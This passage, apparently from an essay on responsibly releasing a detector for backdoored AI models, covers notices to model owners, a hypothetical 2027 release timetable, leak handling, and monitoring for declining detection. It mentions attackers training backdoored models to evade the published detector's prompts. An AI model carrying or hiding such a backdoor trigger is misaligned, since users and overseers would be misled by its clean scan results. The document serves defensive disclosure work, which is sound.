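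Thirty days is a sensible time to allow for a reply or removal. If an owner hasn't answered after two weeks, the team can take the case to a coordinating body, as Anthropic will do after 15 days. Even so, many notices will have no effect. Maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November, although some of those reports were very recent.

Some of the owners will be innocent. The trigger may be a fingerprint a developer added to identify stolen copies, a shortcut the model learned by accident, or the result of poisoned data that the owner downloaded in good faith. A notice should therefore describe what the model does and make no claim about who is responsible. If the owner has a convincing explanation, the team should withdraw the notice, tell everyone who received it, and count the case in its false positive rate. If the two sides still disagree,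 the team can publish its evidence next to the owner's reply. Project Zero similarly publishes its report when a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, with its own assessment of the vendor's response.

### A worked timetable

The timetable below is an example for a detector that recovers triggers. The coordinator is the outsider who runs the blind test, and the five recipients are two hubs, two academic groups and an auditor.

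| Date in 2027 | Day | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 0 | Freeze version 1.0, give the coordinator a copy, and announce the release date | Project lead |
| 19 January | 7 | Give the code to the recipients and fix the list of 1,000 models to scan | Project lead, with the hubs |
| 16 February | 35 | Finish the scan and send the notices | Coordinator, who chooses which flags are strong enough |
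| 2 March | 49 | Take unanswered notices to a coordinating body | Coordinator |
| 18 March | 65 | Remove, label or keep each flagged model | Each hub, for its own site |
| 23 March | 70 | End the test and settle what to withhold | Coordinator for the test, project lead for the withheld parts |
| 5 April | 83 | Have a stranger install the release on a new computer | Project lead |
| 12 April | 90 | Publish the code | Coordinator |

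Because the coordinator has had a copy of the code since January, it will come out on 12 April unless someone stops it. The project lead can decide what to leave out but can't move the date. If a hub needs more time to remove a confirmed model, the coordinator can delay the release once, to 26 April.

Suppose a recipient finds the code on a public forum on Wednesday 24 February, in the second month. The coordinator compares the files with the frozen version and, if they match, tells all the recipients and hubs the same day. Outsiders can now recover the triggers, so the hubs suspend downloads of any flagged models until they have reviewed them. The project lead replaces the prompts and random seeds in any hosted scanner.

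The coordinator then publishes the official code by 3 March, about six weeks early. Seven days is also the limit that Project Zero and Anthropic set for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Withholding the code longer would keep it only from people who don't visit the forum, and some defenders might download a leaked copy that someone has tampered with.

The early release should include a note that testing isn't finished. The testers can carry on and report on 23 March as planned. If the coordinator can't confirm the leak within a week, for instance because the only evidence is a rumour, the original release date stands. The project lead should try to find out who leaked the code, but shouldn't delay the release to do so.

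### What to publish with the code

The documentation released with the code should begin with the detector's known failures. It should list the kinds of model, trigger and behaviour the team tested, how often the detector missed each, and which kinds the team has not tested. It should also explain what a clean result means. For example, if the detector only finds triggers that are fixed strings, a hospital using it should read about that limit before the detection rate.

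The team should list every item it has withheld, with the reason, the holder's name, and a date for reconsidering. Entries should be specific, such as "Twelve test models that evade version 1.0, withheld until version 1.1 or 12 October". If an entry only says "Some materials withheld for security reasons", readers can't tell what is missing, and the team is free to withhold anything.

The list can include a cryptographic commitment to each secret item, using the method described earlier. Anthropic does this for software flaws in a public ledger that had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each entry starts as a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity after reporting it, and the project's name when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the entry stays with a note saying so. This would work well for flagged models, because the team could later prove what it had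 found without accusing anyone in the meantime.

Every scan result should include the versions of the detector, its prompts and its threshold. Otherwise two banks could get different results for the same model and not know why. When the team replaces prompts exposed by publication, it should run both the old and new sets on the same models for a while. If only the new set flags a model, the difference comes from the prompts, possibly because an attacker trained the model to pass the old ones.

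### Watching for a fall in detection

Once the code is public, attackers can start designing backdoors to evade it, and the team needs to notice when they succeed. The number of flagged models is not a reliable measure of this, because if a hub's monthly flags fall from 20 to 5, there may be fewer backdoors, or the detector may be missing most of them.

A better method is to keep making new test models. Every three months, someone who has read the public code trains about 30 backdoored models with current techniques, and the team counts how many the detector misses. Assuming the models are independent, a detector that still catches 88% of backdoored models will miss eight or more of the 30 only about 2% of the time. If its true rate has fallen to 60%, it will miss that many about 96% of the time. Smaller falls are harder to detect, and this check would fail to detect a drop to 70% more than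 a quarter of the time.

The team should also test its detector on real backdoors that other people find, with a different detector or after an incident, and record how many it catches. There may be very few of these, but they come from actual attackers, unlike the test models. Comparing the misses among models uploaded before and after the release date would give the first real evidence of how much publication helped attackers. When detection falls, the team should publish a warning immediately, even if it has no fix, because users are still relying on its clean results.

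### When a delay has become permanent

The clearest sign that a delay is becoming permanent secrecy is a release date that has passed without a new one. VulnCheck, a security company, found such a case about three weeks after Anthropic launched its ledger. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline and were still secret, and another 168 were due within the next month. By November, Anthropic was giving maintainers 30 more days on overdue serious flaws before publishing them. That delay has a stated end, so it isn't permanent secrecy. Outsiders could measure it only because Anthropic had published its dates. VulnCheck also complained that parts of the disclosure policy seemed to contradict each other, which is a good reason for a detector team to state its release date in one sentence.

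A second extension is a worse sign than the first, especially if the reason has changed. If a team delayed release in April to wait for a scan and in July to wait for a better threshold, it will probably have another reason in October. Setting a condition that nobody can check, such as "when the ecosystem is ready", has the same effect as setting no date.

If the recipients have stopped scanning and testing, the closed stage no longer produces anything, and the team should publish. The team should also question its own motives if it has started selling access, because it now earns money from the delay. A restriction that is still temporary usually loosens over time. For example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies a model that finds software flaws. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic let them share their findings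 outside the programme about a month after the launch. The model itself remained restricted.

Continuing to withhold the code also no longer serves its purpose once the code has leaked or a coding agent can rebuild the detector from the paper. Attackers who want the detector can then get it, so further delay mostly affects defenders.
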